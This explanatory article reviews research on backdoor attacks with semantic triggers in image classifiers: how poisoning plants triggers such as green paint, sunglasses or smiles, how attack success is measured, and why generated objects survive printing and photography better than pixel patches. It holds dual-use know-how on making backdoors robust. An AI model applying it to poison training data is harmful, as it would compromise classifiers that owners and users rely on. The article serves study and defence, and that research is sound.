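# How pose, lighting, cropping and data augmentation affect backdoors with semantic triggers in image classifiers

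## What is a semantic backdoor trigger, and how is its robustness measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as car, bird or ship. It learns from a large training set of labelled pictures by adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs match the labels. Anyone who can add pictures or labels to the training set can therefore influence what the classifier learns, and doing so deliberately is called data poisoning. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model performs as its owner expects on all other pictures, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

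Suppose a training set contains cars of many colours, and an attacker labels some of the green ones "bird". Training pushes the model to reproduce every label, including the false ones, and a simple rule that fits them all is to label green cars "bird" and other cars "car". The finished model labels red and white cars correctly but labels a new green car "bird", without anyone having to alter its photograph. The example comes from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), in which the attacker plants the backdoor by submitting a tampered model to a shared training scheme, a stronger method than mislabelling alone.

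A semantic trigger is a meaningful part of the scene, such as green paint, that a person could name and a camera could record without editing.

### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is the static patch, a synthetic pattern stamped with the same pixels at the same place in every poisoned picture. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, used a black-and-grey square three pixels wide. They write the stamping step S as

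$$S(x) = (1-\alpha) \otimes x + \alpha \otimes t$$

where x is the clean picture, t is the trigger pattern, and α is a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel that sets how far the pattern replaces the picture there (⊗ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication). For an opaque patch, α is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere.

If α is small and applies to the whole picture, the same formula gives a faint perturbation that people hardly notice. Other faint triggers are made differently. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic comparison of trigger designs, tested two of them. SSBA uses a neural network to hide a short string in each picture, so the perturbation differs from picture to picture. WaNet bends the picture slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched.

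Some semantic triggers are real objects that a person brings into the scene. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers wearing sunglasses, a bandana, earrings, white tape, dot stickers and two temporary face tattoos, and trained face-recognition models on the photos. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) calls a trigger physical if it is present when the picture is taken and digital if software adds it afterwards. Sunglasses pasted onto a face by software are therefore a digital trigger, though still a semantic one.

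Natural attributes are part of the subject or scene, such as the colour of a car, a racing stripe, a smile or a striped wall in the background. They differ from added objects partly in how much control the attacker has over when the trigger appears. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose a feature that already occurs in the world, so that strangers will set off the backdoor without knowing it, or one that appears only when the attacker supplies it, such as a special hat.

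The literature often doesn't distinguish between objects and attributes as semantic triggers. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classes clothing colour, accessories and background objects all as "semantic". *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more broadly, as any natural but out-of-place input that activates a class. The distinction matters because most experiments on "semantic" triggers use added objects, and there is less evidence on true attributes.

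Berta and colleagues describe work on semantic backdoors as scarcer than work on trigger patterns. Researchers who do study semantic backdoors favour objects over attributes, partly for a practical reason. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, list three ways in which earlier researchers obtained semantic triggers: finding pictures that already contain them, pasting them in, or photographing real objects. Attributes mostly depend on the first method, so the dataset limits how many examples are available. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of striped walls. Photographing objects is also laborious, and *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* calls building such a dataset "daunting",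 but a researcher can give the same sunglasses to ten volunteers more easily than change the colour of ten cars.

### Poisoning rates, labels and success rates

The target label is the wrong class that the attacker wants, "bird" in the example. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger and the target label. Definitions of this rate differ slightly. Wenger and colleagues divide the number of poisoned images by the number of all training images, poisoned and clean, whereas Abad and colleagues divide it by the size of the original training set. If the attacker adds images instead of altering existing ones, a rate of 25% by the first definition is 33% by the second. Rates vary much more between experiments, from 0.5% to 50% in the attack papers that Abad and colleagues tabulated, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its poisoning rate.

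Labelling green cars "bird" is dirty-label poisoning, since the attacker attaches a false label. Abad and colleagues call this the most popular setting in existing work. In clean-label poisoning, the labels look correct to a person, and the attacker manipulates the images so that the model learns to associate the trigger with the target class. Dirty-label poisoning is easier to catch by eye, because anyone looking through the images labelled "bird" would see cars. According to *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, earlier attacks with physical triggers were dirty-label.

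Two numbers describe the finished model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on test images without the trigger, and an attacker wants it close to that of an unpoisoned model. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. In the notation of Li and colleagues, with C for the classifier and y for the true label of picture x,

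$$\mathrm{ASR}(S) = \Pr\left[\,C(S(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\,\right].$$

The condition after the bar excludes pictures that already belong to the target class. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) uses the same definition, but Abbasi and colleagues give the formula without the exclusion. Without it, a backdoor with no effect would still score about 10% on a test with ten equally large classes, because a tenth of the pictures belong to the target class. This is probably why Wenger and colleagues report 10% "attack success" for face-recognition models with no backdoor, since they used each of ten people in turn as the target and averaged the results.

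*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses a stricter variant of the measure, which counts only pictures that the backdoored model classified correctly before the trigger was added. This removes errors unrelated to the backdoor. It works well for triggers that can be stamped or pasted onto a picture, but a photograph of a green car has no earlier version without the trigger to test.

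### Changing the picture

Robustness asks what happens to the success rate when the triggered picture changes. Li and colleagues define transformation robustness as

$$R_T(S) = \mathrm{ASR}(T(S)),$$

where S adds the trigger and T transforms the whole image afterwards. In practice one takes test pictures from the other classes, adds the trigger to each, applies (say) a blur, and counts how many the model still assigns to the target label. T can also be a chain of several operations with randomly drawn strengths.

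R lies between 0 and 1 and is not divided by the success rate before the transformation. A backdoor whose success rate falls from 60% on the original images to 57% on blurred ones scores 0.57, the same as one that falls from 100% to 57%, even though blurring barely affected the first. Readers need the original success rate as well as R to distinguish the two cases.

These are the transformations that matter most here:

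- A flip mirrors the image, usually left to right.
- A crop keeps a rectangle of the image and discards the rest, often enlarging what remains to the original size.
- Colour jitter shifts brightness, contrast, saturation or hue by random amounts.
- Greyscale conversion removes colour and keeps light and dark.
- Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours and so wipes out fine detail.
- Cutout blanks a randomly placed square.
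- Mixup blends two whole images, and blends their labels in the same proportion (70% car and 30% bird, for instance).
- CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image into another and divides the label according to area.

The same operation can have quite different effects during training and at test time. In data augmentation, the person training the model randomly changes the training images, normally without knowing that some carry a trigger. This changes the poisoned images too, so the model learns from many versions of the trigger. A defender applies a test-time transformation to an incoming image just before classification, when the model's parameters are already fixed. Mixup and CutMix combine labels as well as images and are normally used in training.

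Wenger and colleagues transformed images during both training and testing. In training, they flipped images, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width or height. At test time, they added blur, compression and noise to see whether the backdoor survived. Attackers can also use transformations. Li and colleagues randomly transformed only the poisoned images before training, to try to make the backdoor tolerate later changes. When a paper describes a backdoor as "robust to augmentation", it is worth checking which of these it tested.

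### Two measurement traps

A classifier may give a badly distorted image the target label by chance. It has to output some label however little of the image is left, and its mistakes may not be spread evenly across classes. If heavy blur makes every image look like a bird to the classifier, the success rate for the target label "bird" rises even if the trigger has no effect.

Success rates can be hard to interpret, as a print-and-recapture test by Wang and colleagues (2023) shows. They printed digitally triggered pictures, photographed the prints, and ran a dog-breed classifier on the photographs. The WaNet backdoor, which warps the image, reached a success rate of 76%, but the same model's clean accuracy in that test was only 33%. A model that misclassifies two thirds of clean pictures could be assigning many of them to the target breed even without the trigger. Without the rate for an unpoisoned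 model on the same prints, we can't tell how much of the 76% was due to the trigger.

The clearest demonstration of the problem comes from text classifiers. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) examined attacks whose trigger is a style of writing. Rewriting film-review sentences as poetry sent 93% of them to the target label in a poisoned model, but also 79% in a model trained on clean data, so the 93% overstates the backdoor's strength. A conventional trigger scored 100% in the poisoned model and 9% in the clean one. The clean model's rate for poetry was high partly because the rewriting produced sentences unlike any in the training data, and sometimes changed their meaning so that the target label became correct. Film reviews have only two labels, positive and negative, so every mistake on a non-target sentence counts as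 a success, but the effect persisted on a news dataset with four topics (82% clean, 96% poisoned).

Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the two models, which for the poetry attack on film reviews is 14 percentage points. The same subtraction works for transformed images, with R_T computed for the poisoned model and an unpoisoned one on the same pictures. Semantic triggers need this baseline even on undistorted images. Berta and colleagues require that backdoor samples activate the target class in a clean model no more often than random natural pictures do, since otherwise the poisoning would add nothing.

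The other trap concerns where the test pictures come from. Editing an attribute or an object into an existing photograph leaves the rest of that photograph much as it was. A new photograph of the real thing brings its own camera, angle, light and background. Wang and colleagues measured both. They used a generative model to edit objects into training pictures, tested on pictures edited the same way, and then tested on 100 photographs of each real object. With a ResNet-18 classifier (a common mid-sized network) and a poisoning rate of 5%, the success rates were:

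| Trigger | Edited test images | Photographs of the real object |
|---|---|---|
| Red flower, with dogs | 95.65% | 65% |
| Harness, with dogs | 89.69% | 61% |
| Nuts, with food | 93.91% | 60% |
| Strawberry, with food | 91.15% | 62% |

The loss is 29 to 34 points in every case. Raising the poisoning rate to 30% brought the photographed red flower up to 89%, still below what the edited flower reached at a 5% rate. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger's appearance. The edited test pictures were made with the same software as the poisoned training pictures, so the model may have learned some of the software's style along with the flower. The photographs also differed from the training set in everything else they showed.

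Wenger and colleagues (2020) trained face-recognition models on photographs with digitally inserted sunglasses and bandanas, and found that the real items worked about as well at test time as the inserted ones. But their test photographs showed the same ten volunteers as the training set and were taken with the same phone, which may explain much of the difference from Wang's result.

Both studies used objects. The distinction is sharper for natural attributes such as a car's colour, because recolouring a car in a photo leaves its angle and the street unchanged, and a hundred crops of that photo still show only one car. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested each of their attribute backdoors on 1,000 randomly rotated and cropped copies of three held-out pictures. This measures how well the backdoor tolerates rotation and cropping, but only for the three cars pictured.

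## Why does a natural attribute vary more between photographs than a pasted patch?

The appearance of car paint outdoors varies with pose, weather and distance. Three photographs of cars capture little of this variation, even after repeated rotation and cropping. A static patch does not vary in this way because software adds it after the photograph is taken. What the model learns about the patch in training therefore still holds at test time, unless something alters the finished image.

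### Pose, light and distance

Turning the subject changes the shape of an attribute in the picture. A flat surface turned away from the camera by an angle θ appears at about cos θ of its full width, an effect called foreshortening. A stripe across a car door therefore looks half as wide when the car has turned by 60 degrees, and disappears at 90 degrees. Other objects can also hide an attribute. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, checked the labels of CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 facial attributes marked on each. They could not tell whether the mouth was open in at least 797 photographs, as happens when a singer holds a microphone in front of it. A hidden trigger cannot activate the backdoor at test time, and in training it leaves the model with a false label but no visible trigger to associate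 with it.

Lighting changes an attribute's colour and contrast. A camera records roughly the light falling on a surface multiplied by the fraction that the surface reflects, separately for red, green and blue. If the pale stripes on a wall reflect 80% of the light and the dark ones 20%, they differ by 60 units under light of strength 100 and by 30 units under light of strength 50. Automatic exposure can brighten the whole picture, but it helps less when only the wall is in shadow. Coloured light also changes the hue. An orange street lamp gives off little green light, so a green car parked under it looks dull brown.

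An object's size in a photograph depends on its distance from the camera. An object twice as far away appears half as wide and half as tall, so it covers a quarter of the pixels. An earring that covers 100 pixels in a close portrait covers about six at four times the distance.

Size may also affect how easily a model learns the trigger. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues blended faint glasses into training photographs for a face-recognition model and tested it with the same glasses at full strength. With 57 poisoned images, attacks using large purple sunglasses succeeded more than 90% of the time, while those using large black-framed glasses succeeded only 7.25% of the time. They suggest that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the face, though the two pairs also differed in colour.

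There are geometric and optical reasons to expect a loss, but its size depends on the model and can be measured only in experiments with real objects.

### Different instances of the same thing

Even when the camera and lighting are fixed, green cars differ in shade and shape, and scarves fold differently. A person easily recognizes all the scarves as scarves, but a backdoored model may have learned to respond to a much narrower range of appearances.

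Chen and colleagues tested whether other glasses would trigger the backdoor by adding glasses to the faces that had not been used in poisoning. The success rate was 0%. This suited their purposes, because a stranger in ordinary glasses would not trigger the backdoor by accident, but it would be a failure for an attacker who wants every green car to work as a trigger. The result is largely due to the training data, in which every poisoned face had a copy of the same digital glasses, so the model was never trained to respond to any others.

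### An illustration with a threshold

Invented numbers make it easier to see why variation matters. Suppose the model computes a trigger score for each image and outputs the target label when the score exceeds 0.5. Triggered images score 1.0 on average, and dim light lowers every score by 0.3. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (the typical distance of a score from the mean), the share that exceeds a threshold τ is

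$$P(\text{fires}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - \tau}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A patch would have a small σ and a natural attribute a large one.

| Standard deviation | Ordinary light, threshold 0.5 | Dim light, threshold 0.5 | Dim light, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 100% | 98% | about 100% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 69% | 89% |

The same change in lighting lowers the first trigger's success rate by 2 points and the second's by 20. The first trigger's scores vary little, so nearly all of them start far above the threshold and stay above it after they fall. The second trigger's scores are more spread out, and many start just above the threshold and drop below it.

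Lowering the threshold to 0.2 undoes the damage, but more clean images then set off the backdoor by accident. If clean images in ordinary light score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, the share that do so rises from 0.6% to 16%, which the owner would probably notice in ordinary testing.

A real network is trained to give poisoned images the attacker's chosen label and clean images the correct one. It learns to respond to the trigger this way, without a separate trigger score or a threshold set by hand. The same trade-off applies, because a rule loose enough to catch every faint or half-hidden instance of the trigger will also catch clean images that resemble one.

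### Attributes that come in degrees

A face either has sunglasses or doesn't, but a smile can range from a slight curve of the lips to a broad grin. Wu and colleagues had two people independently label the same 1,000 faces. The labelers disagreed about eyeglasses on three faces, all of which had the glasses on top of the head. They disagreed about smiling on 141 faces and arched eyebrows on 406.

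Classifiers have a similar difficulty. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that many CelebA images scored near the boundary between "yes" and "no" for smiling, while few did for eyeglasses, hats or blond hair. The researchers were studying image generators rather than backdoors, and compared how often each attribute appeared in the training photographs and in the generated pictures. The frequency shifted by at least 3.25 percentage points on average for attributes with many images near the boundary, and by as little as 0.71 for the others. Their explanation is similar to the threshold example, in that a modest change in the scores moves more images across the boundary when more of them are close to it.

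How graded an attribute looks to people doesn't always match how cleanly a classifier separates it. Wu's annotators disagreed about blond hair on 101 faces, but Zhang's classifier separated it fairly cleanly. They disagreed about a slightly open mouth on only 17 faces, yet Zhang and colleagues put that attribute in the crowded group. So neither an attacker nor a defender can judge by eye how sharply a model will separate faces with an attribute from faces without it.

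Facial expressions have served as triggers in face recognition. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) used CelebA photographs whose existing labels recorded one of four expressions as its poisoned images. The table lists the success rates of these triggers next to the disagreements that Wu and colleagues counted.

| Expression | Annotator disagreements per 1,000 faces | ASR, poisoning rate 33% | ASR, poisoning rate 50% |
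|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 141 | 70% | 90% |
| Narrowed eyes | 394 | 70% | 60% |
| Arched eyebrows | 406 | 40% | 70% |
| Slightly open mouth | 17 | 30% | 80% |

The ambiguous expressions are not clearly weaker triggers than the others. But each rate is based on ten test photographs, so one photograph can change it by ten percentage points, and the table provides little evidence either way.

### How strong a smile has to be

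A better experiment keeps the expression fixed and varies its strength. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* with a face-forgery detector, a classifier that labels faces "real" or "fake". The attacker wants computer-generated faces to pass as real when they smile in a particular way.

The researchers generated faces with StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a portrait. Shifting the numbers in a certain direction makes the face smile, and shifting them further makes it smile more. The poisoned images were smiling fakes labelled "real", at a poisoning rate of 2.78%. They also added the same fakes without the edited smile, correctly labelled "fake". Without these correctly labelled images, the detector tended to accept all of the attacker's faces as real, whether or not they had the trigger.

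The backdoor succeeded on 86.3% of 1,000 triggered faces at a smile strength of 1.5, and its success rate rose to 97.7% at 2.5. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap with ordinary smiles. They found that the mouth mostly covered less than 2.5% of the face area in the original dataset, so a weak edited smile resembles more clean faces than a strong one does. Success also rose to 95.1% when they kept the smile at 1.5 and made the faces look younger, which fits this explanation because faces with both features are rarer than faces with either one.

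The trigger had the same strength in training and at test time, so these figures show how well a model learns a faint trigger. They don't show how a model trained on one strength responds to a different one, which is closer to the problem of a smile that varies between photographs.

Chen and colleagues separately varied the trigger's strength at test time, using a random pattern blended over the whole face. They trained a model on 115 poisoned images with the pattern at 20% opacity. The backdoor then succeeded on 1.83% of test images at 10% opacity, 53.74% at 20%, and 97.43% at 50%. Part of this steep change comes from their strict scoring, which counted a success only if the model's confidence exceeded 0.85. Still, the pattern was identical in every image, so lowering its opacity was enough to make the backdoor fail almost completely. It is reasonable to worry that a faint smile would also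 make a backdoor fail, but nobody has shown this.

### When the model already uses the attribute

Smiles, sunglasses and green paint occur in ordinary photographs, and a classifier may rely on such features for its normal task. CIFAR-10, for example, has a "frog" class, and green pixels probably count as evidence for it. Training on green cars labelled "bird" then has to overcome that evidence, whereas the label "frog" would fit it. Abbasi and colleagues argue that simple filters often fail to remove semantic triggers because these triggers follow natural patterns in the data.

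In *Color Matters* (June 2026), Herath, Zhao and Bagchi tested whether the colour of an accessory interacts with the target label. They used federated learning, in which several participants train on their own pictures and a server combines their updates into one model. Each of the ten participants held 1,000 CelebA photographs. Two participants were malicious, and each of them had 300 triggered images, their 300 originals and 400 other clean images. The task was to classify hair as black, blond, brown or grey. An image-editing model added a black or white mask, or black or white sunglasses, to the same set of faces, so that mainly the accessory's colour changed.

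These are the attack success rates, with standard deviations. The "defended" columns combine a stronger attack with a server that filters out suspicious updates.

| Accessory and attack | Black, undefended | White, undefended | Black, defended | White, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, black hair to "blond" | 84.7 ± 11.1% | 91.7 ± 2.1% | 71.8 ± 35.5% | 86.1 ± 11.1% |
| Mask, blond hair to "black" | 99.9 ± 0.3% | 91.3 ± 4.2% | 99.8 ± 0.4% | 95.5 ± 0.8% |
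| Sunglasses, black hair to "blond" | 87.9 ± 4.4% | 94.1 ± 2.3% | 90.1 ± 2.6% | 96.9 ± 2.2% |
| Sunglasses, blond hair to "black" | 96.6 ± 1.4% | 93.0 ± 1.1% | 97.7 ± 1.2% | 94.9 ± 1.2% |

In all eight comparisons, white triggers worked better when the target was "blond" and black triggers worked better when it was "black". The masks aimed at "blond" varied so much between runs that those two comparisons are weak evidence on their own, but chance is unlikely to explain why all eight agree. Because the better colour changed with the target, the pattern also can't be explained by one colour simply being easier for the model to learn.

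Herath and colleagues conclude that a trigger works better when its colour is closer to the target class. But in both attacks, the colour that matched the target also contrasted with the original hair colour, as white does with black hair when the target is blond, so contrast could also explain the result. Attacks on brown-haired faces, with "blond" as the target in one and "black" in the other, would help to separate the two explanations. The experiment also used the same trigger colour in training and testing, so it didn't test how a backdoor trained on white sunglasses would respond to the same pair in shadow.

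Colour mattered much less in *BadDet+* (2026), which studied object detectors, models that locate objects in a picture as well as naming them. Changing a blue square trigger to green, red, yellow or multiple colours had a minimal effect on attack success, even though red and yellow blend into many of the traffic signs in the dataset. Detecting signs depends on shape and symbols as well as colour, whereas a hair-colour classifier relies almost entirely on colour. That may explain the difference, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

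### Variation as a teacher

Natural triggers do not necessarily make weaker backdoors, even though they vary more between photographs. The threshold example describes variation in scores, and the score can barely change even when the pixels vary a great deal. Training determines which features the score depends on. If the poisoned images show a trigger at many sizes and angles and in different light, a rule tied to one exact arrangement of pixels will fit few of them, so the model has to learn a feature they share.

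Sarkar and colleagues used photo filters as triggers, which make a face look older or younger, or add makeup or a smile. The filters change each face differently, and the researchers argue that the model learns the characteristics that stay stable rather than the parts that vary. The triggers worked on 58% to 82% of test images at a poisoning rate of 10%, and on 68% to 95% at 15%. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that a model can learn a varying trigger but not exactly what it has learned.

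Experiments with objects support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues gave each poisoned image its own version of the trigger object and report that the backdoor remained robust under visual distortions. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers indoors and outdoors against different backgrounds, and augmentation varied the training images further. With one common network and a poisoning rate of 25%, six of their seven objects still triggered the backdoor at least 98% of the time. Earrings did so only 69% of the time, which the researchers attributed to their position, because the model was less sensitive to the edge of the face than to its centre.

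A model trained on a patch that never varies gets no practice recognizing variations of it. When Han and colleagues rotated test images by 10 degrees, the success rate of a white square in the corner fell from 99.8% to 11%, while the smile's rose from 97.7% to 98.5%. The rotation pushed the square almost out of the frame, so the difference reflects the trigger's position as well as what the model had learned about it.

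Any tolerance a model gains this way depends on what the poisoned images contain. The glasses in Chen's experiment looked the same on every poisoned face, and no other pair set off the backdoor. Thirty photographs of green cars could teach a model to accept many shapes of car and several shades of green, but would teach it little about green paint under a street lamp if they were all taken in daylight.

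## Are semantic triggers less robust than patches?

In experiments that compare semantic triggers with patches, patches usually have a slightly higher success rate on unaltered images, but their success rate falls much further when the images are altered. Semantic triggers have a reputation for making weak backdoors, and *ConSeg* (2025), a study of models that label every pixel of an image, attributes the low success rates of earlier natural triggers to their weaker signal. That claim is about success on unaltered images, not robustness.

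### Moving and darkening a patch

In 2020, Li and colleagues tested how closely a patch at test time has to match the one used in training. They poisoned 25% of the CIFAR-10 training images, stamping a square three pixels wide in the same corner of each. The backdoor succeeded on 100% of test images with the square in that corner. When they moved the square by two or three pixels, in images 32 pixels wide, the success rate fell below 50%.

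They then kept the square in the same place and changed its shade. It was made of black pixels (value 0) and grey pixels (value 128). The attack's success rate dropped steeply as they darkened the grey pixels towards black, but lightening them didn't reduce it. Darkening reduces the contrast inside the square, so the backdoor still worked when the pattern had more contrast than in training, but not when it had less. Chen's experiment with patterns of different opacity gave a similar result.

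Li and colleagues randomly shifted the training images, as is usual, but stamped the square on afterwards, so it was always in the same place during training. When they also randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images, the backdoor survived the same changes at test time. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that patches are inherently fragile, and because it included no semantic trigger, it can't show which kind of trigger is more robust.

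### Generated objects against eight synthetic triggers

Wang and colleagues compared semantic triggers with patches directly in a 2023 paper, revised in 2024. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on 15 dog breeds and 11 kinds of food, with a poisoning rate of 5%. For their semantic triggers, they used an image generator to add an object to each picture, adjusting its size, position and lighting to suit the scene. The main comparison used a red flower for the dogs and nuts for the food.

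The other eight triggers were synthetic. Wang and colleagues first tested all nine on digital images. They then printed triggered images, photographed the prints with a phone from 30 to 40 centimetres away, and classified the photographs. These are the attack success rates:

| Trigger | Dogs, digital | Dogs, recaptured | Food, digital | Food, recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (black-and-white grid patch) | 99.57% | 0% | 99.64% | 6.67% |
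| TrojanNN (semi-transparent stamp) | 99.14% | 7.14% | 96.97% | 20.00% |
| Input-Aware (a different pattern for each image) | 99.71% | 0% | 98.53% | 0% |
| Blended (faint cartoon over the whole image) | 97.29% | 26.19% | 93.48% | 33.33% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 83.57% | 9.52% | 95.31% | 33.33% |
| BPP (reduced range of colours) | 91.29% | 9.52% | 96.45% | 3.33% |
| SSBA (hidden string) | 99.43% | 0% | 96.12% | 6.67% |
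| WaNet (slight warping) | 99.57% | 76.19% | 34.91% | 20.00% |
| Generated flower or nuts | 95.65% | 97.62% | 93.91% | 93.33% |

The claim about weak signals is partly true for digital images. The patch outperformed the flower by about four points, the nuts by about six, and the harness, Wang's other dog trigger, by about ten.

Printing and photographing the images reversed the order. Six of the eight synthetic triggers fell below 10% on dogs, and WaNet's 76% came from a model that misclassified two thirds of the clean prints. The model with the patch backdoor classified the breed correctly on 81% of the patched prints, compared with 88% of the clean ones, so the patch had little effect even though the model could still recognize dogs in the photographs. The food result is weaker evidence against the patch, because that model recognized only 40% of the clean prints.

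Variety among the poisoned images, to which Wang and colleagues attribute the flower's success, is not enough on its own. Input-Aware also gives each image its own visible pattern, yet its success rate fell to zero on both datasets. The variety probably has to resemble the changes that a camera makes, as it does when flowers are drawn at different sizes and in different light.

The patch also varied somewhat in training. Wang and colleagues placed the grid, 30 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, away from the edges so that random cropping would not remove it. Cropping, resizing and flipping then varied its position and size, whereas the square in Li's experiment stayed fixed. The backdoor may have failed because the training images did not include grids blurred and faded by a printer and camera. However, Li and colleagues found that a patch trained with random flips and shrinking worked on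 a handful of photographed prints, so this explanation is uncertain.

The triggers also differed in visibility and size. Several of the synthetic triggers are deliberately faint, and Abbasi and colleagues note that triggers that are harder to see are often more fragile under physical changes and heavy augmentation. The grid patch is a fairer comparison because it is plainly visible, but it covers under 2% of the image. Wang and colleagues argue that a natural-looking object can be larger without arousing suspicion. The flower's advantage also appeared when they blurred, compressed or added noise to digital images, and some of that advantage may come from the flower's size.

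### How many prints were there?

The recapture test was probably very small. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of prints, but every percentage for dogs is a multiple of 1/42, and every percentage for food is a multiple of 1/30. Three prints from each non-target class would make exactly 42 dog prints and 30 food prints.

If so, the flower succeeded on 41 of 42 prints. At its digital rate of 95.65%, it would be expected to succeed on about 40, so the apparent improvement after printing amounts to one picture. The difference between the flower and the patch is much too large to be explained by chance. At 95% confidence, the flower's 41 successes out of 42 imply a true rate of at least about 87%, and the patch's 0 out of 42 implies a true rate of at most about 8%.

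The result also held when the network and poisoning rate changed. Across two datasets, two networks and poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the patch's success rate never exceeded 10% after recapture, and that of the generated objects never fell below 90%. These eight tests may have used the same few source pictures, so they may not be independent. The supplement also lists some clean accuracies for the generated objects that are impossible with 42 or 30 prints, and several of them match the digital results exactly. This makes some of the clean accuracies on prints unreliable but doesn't affect the success rates.

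A smaller problem with the digital comparison is that the two triggers seem to have been tested on different numbers of images. The patch's 99.57% corresponds to 697 of the 700 dog test images outside the target class, but the flower's percentages fit a total of 598. Wang and colleagues used a vision-language model to reject unnatural or failed edits, so they probably left out about a hundred images in which the generator hadn't drawn an acceptable flower.

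Only four of the 14 objects that a language model suggested for the food images passed the threshold for successful insertion. The results therefore apply to objects that an image generator can draw well, and may not hold for every object an attacker might choose.

### From generated flowers to real ones

A photographed print still shows the generated flower, so it tests whether the backdoor still works after printing and photography, but not whether the model recognizes a new flower in a new scene. With photographs of real flowers, the success rate was only 65%.

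The triggers worked more often when more of the training images were poisoned. At poisoning rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the real flower succeeded 79%, 83% and 89% of the time. The harness, nuts and strawberry rose from 60% to 62% at the lowest poisoning rate to 81% to 83% at the highest. With 100 photographs per trigger, each figure has a margin of error of up to ten points, but all four triggers improved at every step. To reach the highest success rates, an attacker would need to control 30% of the training set, which is much harder than controlling 5%.

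With a second network, VGG19-BN, the two food triggers reached 100% at a poisoning rate of 30%, up from 75% and 72% at a rate of 20%. Neither the dog triggers nor the other network showed such a jump. Relying on this jump would be unwise until it has been replicated.

The researchers took more than 70% of the photographs themselves and collected the rest from social media. They did not photograph a real grid patch for the dog classifier, so the real flower's 65% has no directly comparable patch result. Comparing it with the patch's 0% on prints would exaggerate the flower's advantage or disadvantage in ways that are hard to predict.

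*DiffPhysBA* (2024), which studies models that recognize the same pedestrian in different photographs, also describes a "domain gap" between generated and real triggers and adjusts the image generator to narrow it. The gap isn't always large enough to defeat the attack. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) reports high success rates on photographs of real objects, such as red balloons, even though the edited training images looked unrealistic. Its driving models take both images and text, so the result may not apply to ordinary classifiers.

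### The same glasses, pasted and generated

A test of whether a trigger's meaning makes it robust would keep the object the same and change only how it appears in training. Wang and colleagues came close to this in an experiment on face verification, where a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. Their backdoor makes the model mistake anyone with the trigger for the attacker's chosen person.

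They used green glasses in two attacks, with a poisoning rate of 1%. For one, they photographed a pair of glasses, cut out the image and pasted it onto every poisoned face. For the other, an image generator drew green glasses separately on each face. They also tested generated bandanas and a chessboard patch on the cheek. The last column gives the results for people wearing the real items or a piece of paper with the chessboard on it.

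| Trigger | Digital | Recaptured prints | Real item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard patch | 84.79% | 58.08% | 68.78% |
| Green glasses, pasted | 91.30% | 59.17% | 63.31% |
| Green glasses, generated | 91.07% | 83.96% | 80.52% |
| Bandana, generated | 98.98% | 94.47% | 91.64% |

Pasted and generated glasses did equally well on digital images, but after recapture the pasted glasses lost 32 points and the generated ones lost only 7. The generated glasses also did 17 points better when people wore real ones, even though the pasted picture showed the exact pair worn in the test and the generator had only drawn glasses of the same general kind.

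Both attacks used a semantic trigger, so the trigger's meaning can't explain the difference between them. The pasted glasses behaved much like the chessboard patch, and did slightly worse than it in the test with real items. With the pasted glasses, as with the patch, the model had learned from near-identical copies of the trigger.

The comparison isn't fully controlled. Besides varying more, the generated glasses may fit the face better and have more realistic shadows. The pasted glasses may also be fainter, which alone could explain some of the loss. Wang and colleagues call the pasted version "Blended", the name of an attack that normally makes its trigger partly transparent, but they don't give the opacity of the glasses. The bandanas did even better than the generated glasses, but the object changed as well as the method, so that result is weaker evidence about the effect of variety.

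The success rates in this table also need a different baseline from those for dogs and food, because the model has only two possible answers. Two other attacks, SIG and WaNet, scored between 47% and 50% both before and after recapture, which may be roughly what an attack with no effect scores on this test. If so, the backdoor triggered by the pasted glasses had almost stopped working after recapture, when it scored 59%. Results for an unpoisoned model on the same triggered faces would settle this, but Wang and colleagues don't report them.

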